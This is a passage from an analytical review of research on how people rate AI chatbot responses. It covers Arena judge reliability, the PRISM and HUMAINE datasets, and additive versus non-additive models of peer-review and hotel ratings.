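The accuracy scores are the weak point. To check them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score both responses in 1,400 battles and grouped the scores into low (0–3), mid (4–6) and high (7–10). With the sample weighted to represent all the responses, Claude and GLM agreed on the group 81% of the time. But of the responses that GLM scored as mid, Claude scored only 46% as mid, with 37% high and 17% low.

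Errors like these flatten the curve by mixing good and bad responses under the same score. Suppose Claude's groups were correct, and each step down, from high to mid and from mid to low, really lowered the log-odds by 1. GLM's mid group would then have an average loss of about 0.80 relative to the true high group. Claude moved 9% of GLM's high group down and 25% of its low group up. If those responses all belong in the mid group, the average losses for GLM's high and low groups are about 0.09 and 1.75. The steps between GLM's groups would appear to be about 0.71 and 0.95 instead of 1, so a straight line would seem to flatten slightly towards the top.

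The estimated curve bends far more than that. Falling from 8 to 5 lowers the estimated value by 0.26, while falling from 5 to 2 lowers it by 1.4, so disagreement about which group a response belongs in is unlikely to explain most of the bend. But scores of 7 and 10 are in the same group, so comparing groups misses any disagreement between them, and the curve is flattest in that range. The judges ordered the two responses in a battle the same way 78% of the time by group but only 58% of the time by exact score, counting ties, so the finer distinctions may be much noisier. Claude also makes mistakes, and this check can't detect errors that both judges share.

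Judge error could also exaggerate the difference between prompts. Accuracy may seem to matter less on prompts that call for long answers partly because the judge scores those answers less reliably. The judges disagreed about which group a response belonged in 27% of the time when the prompt or response was very long, compared with 17% otherwise.

### Personal rankings of 115 users

Following the same people over many votes shows their differences more directly. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. They used both the Bradley–Terry model and Elo, a rating system from chess that they applied by updating two models' ratings after each vote. On average, a user's ranking correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall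 ranking does not represent most users.

There are too few votes per user to support such a strong conclusion. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, so each model appeared about six times per user. If everyone had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points on Arena's scale, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would limit the average correlation to about 0.6 for a user with 59 votes and 0.4 for one with 25. The Elo result is not far from that. The much lower Bradley–Terry figure comes from the same people's votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap. Bradley–Terry estimates are probably just unstable with so few votes.

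Gârbacea and colleagues could partly predict a user's ranking from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For Elo, this cut the error by 35% compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. The test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose their predictor's design based on how well it performed on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Even a real improvement could come from differences in what people ask about rather than in what they like in an answer.

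Comparing groups of users avoids the shortage of votes per person. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that preferences between models varied more with age than with ethnicity or political affiliation. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena votes agree much more within a language than across languages. Some of their groups had as few as 50 votes, and they measured agreement on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, which overstates the agreement. Votes may also differ between languages because some models write a given language better than other models do, even if speakers of every language want the same things from an answer.

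## Stated priorities, perceived attributes and ratings in the PRISM dataset

The PRISM dataset records what each person said they wanted from a chatbot and how they then rated real responses, so researchers can check whether the two match. Fradkin and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer people's tastes from pooled votes.

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Of these, 1,396 then conversed with 21 language models, all now long out of date.

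### What participants rated

Participants gave four kinds of rating:

1. Before chatting, they moved sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was that an AI model had each of several attributes, such as producing "factual and informative responses".
2. In each conversation, up to four models answered their opening prompt, and they rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded these ratings as numbers from 1 to 100 but didn't display them.
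3. After the conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening answer had performed on seven of the attributes.
4. They then rated how much each of the seven had mattered when they chose that answer over the others.

Kirk and colleagues asked for six conversations per person: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about a controversial topic. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, give the average ratings:

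| Attribute | Stated importance | Performance of the chosen answer | Importance in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 85.1 | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Reflecting my values | 54.2 | 74.2 | 67.0 |

### Perceived safety and the reasons for a choice

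Safety has the highest average rating for performance, but its average rating for importance in the choice is 13 points lower, the widest such gap in the table. Kirk and colleagues found that the two ratings of the chosen answer were strongly correlated for most attributes. The correlation was much weaker for safety, so they concluded that being safer may do little to get a model chosen. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each participant's own conversations, with an association between the two ratings of 0.20 for safety and between 0.31 and 0.58 for the other attributes.

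People may still care about safety. If all four answers to a recipe request are safe, for example, safety is no reason to prefer one of them.

PRISM participants rated attributes only for the answer they chose, so the dataset can't show how much safety would matter if the answers differed more. This also means that researchers can't regress the overall ratings directly on participants' own perceptions of each answer, and have to get the attribute scores from another source.

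### Twelve text features

Kirk and colleagues first tried to explain the scores with a regression on a few text properties. Length and numbered lists raised an answer's score and refusals lowered it, but the properties explained only 6% of the variance. Much of the rest probably came from differences between raters and prompts, which the regression did not control for.

Chen and colleagues removed them by comparing only answers to the same prompt. They used 29,347 opening answers and the formula

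$$s_{cj} = \text{conversation}_c + \text{model}_{cj} + \text{position}_{cj} + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \text{error}_{cj}$$

where $s_{cj}$ is the rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$, $x_{cjk}$ is its score on text feature $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the weight on that feature. The model and position terms are the effects of which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The conversation term absorbs everything the answers in a conversation share, including the prompt and the rater's generosity.

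Seven of the twelve features are text proxies for the attributes in the survey. The other five are properties that the survey never asked about. The weights are in rating points per standard deviation of the feature within conversations:

| Text feature | Survey attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of word count) | – | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | – | −2.14 |
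| Lists and headings | – | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | – | 0.19 |
| Praise and validation | – | 0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Phrases that urge caution | Safety | 0.05 |

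The model and position terms alone give an R-squared of 0.195. Adding the seven proxies raises it to 0.226, adding the other five features instead raises it to 0.231, and adding all twelve raises it to 0.256. This rise of 0.061 probably understates how much the features matter, because some models consistently write longer answers or refuse more often, and the model terms already account for those differences. The remaining 74% of the variance includes noise, interactions and properties that no feature measures, such as whether an answer is true.

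Length has the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues told the models to write about 50 words and the median answer had 57. At that length, extra words often add something useful, and participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length fell to 1.84 but remained clearly positive.

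For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original study to chat with four new models. An LLM scored the model's replies in each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking friendliness. Taking clear positions had no detectable association with ratings. The scores cover whole conversations, so participants may also have drawn more specific or flattering replies from models they already liked.

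### One attribute measured in three ways

If stated priorities mean anything, people who say they value factuality should reward it more than others do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each attribute's weight vary with the rater:

$$\text{weight of attribute } k \text{ for person } i = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is the importance person $i$ gave attribute $k$ relative to their own average for the seven attributes, in standard deviations. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that people who give attribute $k$ a higher priority also reward it more, which is an interaction between the attribute and the rater.

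The result depends on how the researchers measure the attribute. They tried three measures, which for factuality work as follows:

- **Text proxy:** the rate of numbers and capitalised words in the answer.
- **Combination of cues:** a weighted sum of all twelve text features, with weights chosen to predict how factual participants said their chosen answers were. This follows the lens model.
- **Other people's perceptions:** the average factuality rating that other participants gave to the model that wrote the answer. Every answer by that model gets the same score.

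| Measure | Average $\gamma$ over the seven attributes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Combination of cues | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.93 | 0.23 |

Most of the text proxies are poor measures of the attributes they stand for. The rate of numbers and capitalised words had an association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, and cautious phrases had one of −0.01 with perceived safety. A researcher using only the proxies would conclude that people's stated priorities have almost nothing to do with their ratings, but a person who values factuality has no reason to give higher ratings to responses with more capitalised words.

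Other people's perceptions are closer to what the survey asked about. The match is also specific to each attribute, since the average $\gamma$ fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute.

However, 0.93 exaggerates the practical size of the effect, because it describes a full standard deviation's advantage on one attribute with the other six held equal, which real models hardly ever have. Models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on all of them, and the seven sets of perceptions correlate at 0.92 on average. Because each person's relative priorities sum to zero, the part that a model's seven scores share cancels out of the average $\gamma$, so the estimate depends on small differences between those scores.

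Chen and colleagues also ran the test on those differences alone, after subtracting each model's general quality, and got 0.29 with a standard error of 0.08. We would expect about this result if they rescaled the differences to a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.92, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.26 before rescaling, and 0.93 × 0.26 is 0.24. So 0.29 is probably the fairer figure to compare with the text proxies' 0.08. It is still clearly above zero, but the gap between the two figures is slightly under two standard errors if the estimates are independent.

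Perceptions may also do better than proxies because each score averages many people's ratings, which removes noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the advantage of measuring what people perceive.

### What people ask for and the reasons they give

Many participants mentioned the length of answers in their written comments, although nobody had asked them how much they cared about it. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers, then checked whether those requests predicted how the same people rated other conversations.

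People who asked for shorter answers more often put less weight on length. A one-standard-deviation increase in these requests was associated with a weight 0.78 points lower, or 0.68 points lower when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The true relationship could be stronger or weaker, because the rules for detecting these requests found only about a fifth of them, and about a quarter of what they flagged was not such a request. People's relative priorities on the seven sliders did not detectably predict their weight on length.

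The reasons people gave for a choice closely followed their perceptions. People who said that an answer was creative usually also said that they chose it for its creativity (standardised association 0.55). Reasons had almost no association with the text features (0.03 for the matching proxy and 0.05 for length). The 0.55 may be inflated, because participants answered the questions about perceptions and reasons one after the other, and the two were worded almost identically.

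*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a wider gap between people's stated and actual priorities when they choose which emails an AI should draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no correlation with their choices. The effort an email required, which they ranked only slightly lower, had a correlation of 0.60. Both correlations are based on only 16 types of email. The study also attributes 61.7% of a model's predictive power to interactions between attributes, such as people wanting more help when an email is both laborious and from someone important. But the product of two attributes also includes much of their separate effects, so this figure doesn't show that adding up separate attribute scores would predict choices badly.

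### Predicting one person's ratings

People seem to differ in what they reward. Chen and colleagues estimate an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, after adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, the same share that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena votes.

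Knowing that people differ is much easier than knowing what a particular person likes. With a median of six conversations each, the weights from one half of a person's conversations had a correlation of only about 0.02 with those from the other half. Personal information was therefore of little use for predicting which of two answers someone would rate higher:

| Model | Change in held-out accuracy |
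|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | 65.8% (baseline) |
| Adding written requests about length and formatting | +0.13 points |
| Adding the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 points |
| Adding stated priorities, with text proxies | −0.23 points |
| Adding demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 points |
| Using boosted decision trees, with no personal information | +1.11 points |

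About 0.35 percentage points of the accuracy gain in the last row came from fitting the model to pairs of answers instead of individual ratings, which a linear model can do too. With these features and this amount of data, the trees added the other 0.76 points by representing curves and interactions. Restricting each tree to a single split would make the model additive, and comparing that version with the full one would show how much of the gain came from interactions.

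*PRISM-X* tested personalisation with returning PRISM participants. 92% of them agreed that their old written descriptions of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues had trained one model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants rated the adapted model only 1.5 points higher out of 100.

No method could have predicted these participants' preferences perfectly. They rated and ranked the same four models in the same session, but their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time.

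### Weights that change with the prompt

Chen and colleagues also let the weights depend on the type of conversation and the length of the prompt. They report how much each weight changes relative to unguided conversations. If we assume that the overall weights average the three conversation types in proportion to their numbers, we can work out approximate weights for each type:

| Feature | Unguided conversations | Controversial topics | Difference |
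|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.8 | 6.4 | +1.68 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 4.3 | 2.9 | −1.43 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.7 | −1.5 | +1.18 |

Length also mattered more after long prompts, with its weight rising by 1.38 points per standard deviation of prompt length.

These interactions make sense, since a question about abortion needs a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and people may find it reasonable for a chatbot to decline to take sides. None of the three weights changes sign, so the interactions resemble the bonus case and not the reversal case. The regression has no terms for interactions between two attributes of the same answer, so it can't show, for example, whether length is worth less in an irrelevant answer.

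### Toxic prompts and toxic answers

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) scored the opening prompts and the answers in PRISM with Google's Perspective API. The API estimates the probability that a text is toxic, compassionate, well reasoned and so on.

Toxic answers received lower ratings on average, but the difference was smaller when the user's own prompt was toxic. For the logarithm of the rating, the weight on a toxic answer was −0.66 and the interaction with a toxic prompt was +0.24. If −0.66 roughly describes the effect after a harmless prompt, the effect after a completely toxic prompt would be about −0.42, so people who wrote toxic prompts probably still preferred non-toxic answers on average.

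Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that personalised chatbots could reinforce such users' preference for toxic answers. But that preference could come from the prompt rather than the person, since someone who asks for an insult wants a rude answer. Models also tended to give more toxic answers to toxic prompts.

Toxicity lowered an answer's average rating but raised the odds that it was the best of its group, mainly on controversial topics. This may be because toxic answers divided people. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 10 to 5 counts as much as one from 100 to 50, so a few very low ratings can pull the average down even if other people put the toxic answer first.

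Good reasoning combined with nuance was the strongest predictor of high ratings, and it also counted for more on controversial topics. It counted for less among people who said that an AI should reflect their values. Chen and colleagues found that the people who cared most about an AI reflecting their values also gave less weight to length. The two results may be the same pattern, because careful reasoning makes responses longer and Kyrychenko and colleagues did not control for length.

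### Separate votes and the overall vote in HUMAINE

PRISM has people's perceptions of only one answer per prompt. In HUMAINE, a project by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, participants in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. They then compare both models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction and trust, voting for a winner or a tie on each, and finally choose an overall winner.

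People chose ties far less often when voting on overall preference than when voting on most separate attributes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which covers the project's first 28 models, reports ties in 10% of overall votes and 65% of votes on trust. On communication style, 17% to 20% of votes were ties, depending on age. On task performance, ties rose from 32% among people under 35 to 39% among those aged 55 and over.

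Having a clear favourite despite several ties is compatible with an additive model. If people call a tie whenever two models differ by less than half a point, a model that is 0.3 points better on each of four dimensions would tie on all of them, but its total would be 1.2 points higher. The overall choice could also depend on something outside the four dimensions. The many ties on trust suggest that everyday conversations rarely test it, as with safety in PRISM.

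Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) sorts about 49,000 decisive overall votes by how they relate to the votes on the four dimensions:

| Pattern | Share of votes | Votes on the four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | All favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | 41% | Some favour the overall winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | 17% | At least one favours the loser |

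In a sweep or a focus vote, no dimension favours the loser, so a sum with any positive weights picks the right winner. An analyst could choose positive weights at random, as Dawes did, and still get at least 83% of the votes right. Only the flips show how people trade one dimension off against another, and a flip is still compatible with a sum if the winner's advantages outweigh its disadvantage. To find a violation of additivity, the analyst would have to look for inconsistent trade-offs among the flips.

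The sweeps may partly reflect a halo effect. A single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five votes, and Prolific concludes that people mostly record one general impression. In an earlier pilot study with 30 ratings, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so participants were effectively rating the two as the same attribute, much as HelpSteer2's annotators did with correctness and helpfulness.

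Prolific also found that it could predict the overall winner from the conversation only 66% of the time. There is no reason to expect this figure to match the 65%, though Prolific suggests that the similarity is no coincidence. The 66% is an accuracy, and guessing would give 50%, while the 65% is a share of variance, which starts from zero.

HUMAINE's results for length differ from PRISM's. After controlling for the strength of the models, Prolific found that a one-standard-deviation increase in verbosity multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96, a slight disadvantage. Achieving the user's goal multiplied them by 1.28 and sycophancy by 1.12. The difference is probably due to PRISM's 50-word limit, which HUMAINE doesn't have. Extra words help very short answers but stop helping once answers are long enough. A single weight on length fitted to either dataset would therefore predict preferences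 badly in the other.

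## Reviewers' criterion scores and overall ratings

Chen and colleagues predicted PRISM ratings slightly better with decision trees than with a weighted sum, but they did not work out how much of the gain came from interactions between attributes. Kitch and Shah compared weighted sums with a much more flexible model, using academic peer reviews and hotel reviews instead of ratings of AI responses.

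### Why peer reviews and hotel reviews suit the test

Reviewers for the ICLR conference score each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating. Tripadvisor users rate the whole of their stay at a hotel, and can also give it one to five stars for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. In both cases, the same person gives the criterion scores and the overall rating.

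A reviewer's own soundness score reflects only the flaws the reviewer noticed, so missed errors can't create an apparent interaction, although they can in studies of AI responses. These data can therefore show how people combine their perceptions.

The drawback is the halo effect, since a reviewer may settle on an overall rating first and then pick criterion scores to justify it. The fitted model would then describe how people fill in review forms, which may differ from how they reach a verdict.

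### From a prescribed rule to a learned one

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes an attempt by the organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, to dictate how reviewers should combine their scores. The organisers wanted exciting papers with flaws to beat safe, solid ones. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria. The instructions, which many reviewers ignored, told them to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and a 1 on none. A dull paper could therefore qualify by being clearly written.

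An additive score can reproduce the rule, even though the rule doesn't look like a weighted sum. A paper gets one point for each 5 or 6, nothing for each 2, 3 or 4, and minus eight points for each 1, and it is strongly accepted if the total is positive. Additive models are very flexible if each criterion can have its own curve and a cut-off can be applied to the total.

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed learning the rule from the reviews. They assume that each reviewer has some way of turning criterion scores into a rating, and that a higher score never lowers the rating. They then look for the one function $f$ that best represents the whole community, by minimising

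$$\left\{\sum_i \Big[\sum_a |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p\Big]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

where $y_{ia}$ is reviewer $i$'s rating of paper $a$ and $x_{ia}$ is the list of criterion scores. A higher $p$ gives more weight to large misses on single papers, and a higher $q$ gives more weight to reviewers whose ratings fit badly overall. They prove that only $p = q = 1$ satisfies three conditions:

- If all reviewers give a paper the same rating, so does $f$.
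- If one paper's ratings are at least as good as another's, $f$ does not rank it lower.
- No reviewer can pull $f$ closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

With $p = q = 1$, the method adds up the absolute errors over all reviews. When it was applied to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, the papers it selected overlapped 79.2% with those the conference had accepted. The method neither requires the function to be additive nor tests whether it is.

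### Isotonic regression with a penalty

A function is isotonic if raising any criterion score never lowers its output. Isotonic regression finds the isotonic function with the smallest squared error. Within this constraint, it can predict a different rating for each of the 64 possible combinations of ICLR's three criterion scores. If the average ratings of some combinations violate the constraint, the regression merges them into a single prediction.

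In the reversal example from the start, wrong answers score 2 if they are hesitant and 1 if they are assertive. An isotonic regression constrained so that assertiveness never lowers a score would give both 1.5, and leave right answers at 3 if hesitant and 4 if assertive. It would capture the benefit of assertiveness for right answers but not the harm to wrong ones. The method therefore suits criteria such as soundness better than attributes such as length or tone, which people sometimes dislike.

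With few reviews, so much freedom lets the regression fit noise. Kitch and Shah therefore add a penalty for departing from a linear model:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{x}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the isotonic function, $g$ is the linear model closest to $f$, $N$ is the number of reviews and $K$ is the number of distinct score combinations in the data. If $\lambda$ is 0, there is no penalty and $f$ can be any isotonic function, while an infinite $\lambda$ forces $f$ to be a weighted sum.

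To choose the penalty strength $\lambda$, they fit the model to three quarters of the reviews with each of 20 values and keep the value that best predicts the remaining quarter. This cross-validation also tests linearity. If people use a weighted sum, the model's extra freedom only fits noise, so a strong penalty should give the best predictions. Otherwise, a strong penalty forces the model into the wrong shape.

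Kitch and Shah tested the procedure on simulated data with two criteria and 50 to 1,000 ratings. The table shows how often the procedure selected each kind of penalty.

| True preferences | No penalty | Intermediate | Fully linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.2% | 47.5% | 49.3% |
| Criteria multiply (Cobb–Douglas) | 33.5% | 64.0% | 2.5% |
| Weakest criterion decides (Leontief) | 46.2% | 51.9% | 1.9% |

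The procedure rarely selected no penalty when the preferences were truly linear, so selecting no penalty is evidence against linearity. But the best penalty also depends on sample size. In a dataset of 3,850 ratings of designs for a NASA robot, cross-validation selected no penalty for the 3,042 ratings by people without relevant expertise, a strong penalty for all the ratings together, and a fully linear model for the 89 ratings by people with expertise in both robotics and aerospace. With only 89 ratings, a linear model may be selected because there is too little data to fit anything else.

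Kitch and Shah prove that their method's error is at most a constant factor worse than linear regression's when preferences are linear, and that it shrinks to zero for any isotonic preferences as the data grow. With $N$ reviews and $d$ criteria, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$. Halving this bound therefore takes about eight times as many reviews with three criteria, 64 times as many with six, and over 500 million times as many with the 29 properties that Li and colleagues used for Chatbot Arena.

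### How ICLR reviewers combine their scores

Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions to ICLR 2026. They modelled overall ratings as a function of criterion scores, with a penalty on nonlinearity. Cross-validation selected a penalty of zero, and the fully linear model had the highest held-out error of all the penalty strengths. They conclude that reviewers do not use a weighted sum of criterion scores to reach their overall ratings.

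They also found a large interaction between the criteria on the rating scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. An extra point on one criterion raised the predicted rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. This resembles the bonus case, where assertiveness adds more to a right answer than to a wrong one. Kitch and Shah got similar results for ICLR 2025.

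However, they don't report how much worse the linear model predicted the 2026 ratings. For earlier years, they give the average squared errors:

| Conference | Linear model | Flexible model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 1.518 | 1.491 | 1.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | 1.531 | 1.462 | 4.5% |
| ICLR 2025 | 1.280 | 1.257 | 1.8% |

In 2025, this means a typical error of 1.12 rating points instead of 1.13. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the test may have been too weak to detect them. Kitch and Shah give a separate margin of error for each model, but both models predict the same reviews, so a set of reviews that is unusually hard to predict would raise both models' errors. Comparing the two models' errors review by review would remove much of this shared uncertainty.

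Kitch and Shah found that contribution supplied 47% of the criteria's power to predict the overall rating, followed by soundness and then presentation. They calculated these shares with Shapley values, which divide the reduction in held-out error among the criteria, just as SHAP values divide a prediction among attributes. This method splits information that two criteria share between them, so the 47% isn't a weight in a formula. Contribution may predict the rating best partly because it is the closest of the three to an overall verdict.

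Even the flexible model's predictions differed from reviewers' ratings by 0.9 points on average. Some of this gap comes from rounding, because reviewers can only give even numbers. If the predictions were spread evenly between those numbers, rounding alone would produce an average gap of 0.5. Kitch and Shah estimate that replacing every rating with the model's prediction would change 16% of acceptance decisions, under a simplified process that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings.

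Many of the 2026 ratings may not be purely human judgments. ICLR (2025) described a policy that required reviewers to disclose any LLM use. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and over half as having some AI involvement. A human may still have chosen the scores in an AI-written review, but if an LLM chose them, it could have combined them differently than a person would.

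Kitch and Shah found such differences in an experiment with ICLR 2024 papers. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B review the papers, then compared the ratings predicted by a model of each LLM with those predicted by a model of the human reviewers. The typical difference was about 1 point for GPT-4o and 2.3 points for Llama. Both LLMs are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about the LLMs that reviewers used for 2026. Refitting the 2026 model without the reviews that Pangram flagged would show whether those reviews affect the interaction.

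### Why better hotel models barely improve predictions

Kitch and Shah also fitted both models to Tripadvisor ratings and tested them on the 20% of reviews they had set aside. One dataset covers all types of trip in 2019, and the others cover business, couples' and family trips from 2014 to 2019. Errors are in squared stars.

| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, flexible | Reduction | Function error, linear | Function error, flexible | Reduction |
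|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 11.6% | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69.1% |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 8.0% | 0.031 | 0.014 | 54.6% |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 8.0% | 0.026 | 0.012 | 54.2% |
| Family | 0.219 | 0.200 | 8.3% | 0.030 | 0.011 | 61.3% |

Prediction error measures how far the model's predictions are from individual ratings. Function error estimates how far they are from the preference function, which is the average rating people give for each combination of criterion scores. The difference between the two errors is noise. For example, two guests may give a hotel the same six criterion scores but different overall ratings, and no formula based on those scores can predict both correctly.

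For the 2019 reviews, noise contributes about 0.204 to either model's prediction error. The linear model adds 0.041 and the flexible model adds 0.013. The flexible model therefore removes 0.028 of error, which is a small part of the linear model's total of 0.245 but most of the 0.041 that any model could remove.

The linear model typically differs from the preference function by 0.20 stars and the flexible model by 0.11. Individual guests' ratings differ from the function by about 0.45 stars, so the improvement hardly matters for predicting one person's rating. It matters more to someone who wants to know what travellers value, or to rank hotels by their criterion scores.

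Kitch and Shah estimated the noise by fitting the best possible isotonic function to the test reviews themselves. The six criteria allow 15,625 score combinations, and the 2019 dataset has only about 66,000 test reviews, so this function must also fit some of the noise. The noise estimate is therefore too low, which makes both models' function errors too high by the same amount, so the true percentage reductions are probably larger than those in the table.

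The hotel results don't show that criteria interact. With the other criteria fixed at three stars, raising service from one star to two had a large effect on the overall rating, while raising service, location or value from four stars to five had almost none. Kitch and Shah did not fit an additive model with a curve for each criterion, so most of the improvement over linear regression could come from these diminishing returns.

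### A grid of scores that no sum can order

Kitch and Shah also prove how badly simpler models can do in the worst case. One proof uses the following grid of ratings, multiplied here by 10 and labelled with two of ICLR's criteria:

| | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Soundness 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Soundness 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Ratings rise along every row and column, so each criterion is preferentially independent of the other. But no sum can put the nine ratings in the right order:

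- A paper with soundness 2 and contribution 1 beats one with soundness 1 and contribution 2 (3 against 2). In a sum, going from 1 to 2 must therefore be worth more on soundness than on contribution.
- A paper with soundness 3 and contribution 2 beats one with soundness 2 and contribution 3 (8 against 7). Going from 2 to 3 must therefore also be worth more on soundness.
- Going from 1 all the way to 3 should then be worth more on soundness too. But a paper with soundness 3 and contribution 1 loses to one with soundness 1 and contribution 3 (4 against 6).

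This violates double cancellation, one of Luce and Tukey's conditions for additivity. The violation depends only on the order of the ratings, so changing the spacing of the rating scale can't make an additive model fit.

Kitch and Shah build larger grids from this pattern to prove that, for some isotonic preferences, every additive model misorders a fixed share of all pairs, even if it can also transform the overall score nonlinearly. However, the constant factor in their comparison with random guessing is large, since the proof guarantees errors on only about one pair in 81, while guessing gets half of all pairs wrong.

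Another result is about the size of prediction errors, and it also covers models that multiply criteria together, provided each criterion has a single curve. When the number of score levels is a multiple of four, the proof guarantees only that the typical error in the worst case is at least about 1.5% of the rating scale. The true worst case may be much worse than either result guarantees, but the proofs don't show that additive models are ever nearly useless.

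Their result about misleading weights is easier to imagine in practice. Suppose an item scores 1 if it meets both of two criteria, 0.25 if it meets only the first, and 0 otherwise. The first criterion is worth more on its own. But if the dataset contains no items that meet only the second, a linear regression without an intercept gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75.

### Could a curved rating scale explain the ICLR interaction?

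ICLR 2026 reviewers might add up the criterion scores and then convert the total into a rating on a scale that is compressed at the bottom and stretched at the top. Rejecting the linear model for their ratings therefore doesn't mean that they combine criteria non-additively in the stronger sense.

Suppose that each extra point in the total adds 0.4 to the rating up to a total of 7, and 1.2 after that. If the other two criteria are both 2, raising the third from 2 to 3 moves the total from 6 to 7 and adds 0.4. If they are both 3, the same change moves the total from 8 to 9 and adds 1.2. The effect of the improvement appears to depend on the other criteria, but only because the scale is curved. Relabelling the top score in the bonus case removed its interaction for the same reason.

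Halo effects could produce the same pattern. Suppose a reviewer's rating is a single impression of the paper, and each criterion score is that impression plus independent, normally distributed noise. The best prediction of the rating then depends only on a weighted total of the criterion scores. If the impressions are not normally distributed, for example because many papers seem about equally good, the relationship between the total and the rating will be curved.

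Kitch and Shah's simulations can't rule out a curved scale either, because applying a curve to a sum can reproduce both of their non-linear examples. Taking logarithms is enough for preferences that multiply criteria, as in Smith and Dyer's example. The weakest-criterion rule needs a curve with steps. If two criteria count equally, scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can be replaced by penalties of 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1. The total penalty is 82 to 162 if the weaker score is 1, 28 to 54 if it is 2, 10 to 18 if it is 3, and so on. These ranges never overlap, so the total identifies the weaker score.

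To separate the explanations, we could fit four models to the ICLR reviews and compare their held-out errors:

1. A weighted sum.
2. A sum with a curve for each criterion.
3. The same sum, followed by a curve for the overall rating.
4. The full isotonic regression.

If the third model predicted as well as the fourth, a curved scale would be enough to explain the steepening. If the fourth still did better, reviewers would be combining criteria in a way that no rescaling could make additive. A common version of the third model is an ordinal regression with a separate effect for each level of each criterion, because it estimates the boundaries between ratings instead of assuming equal steps.

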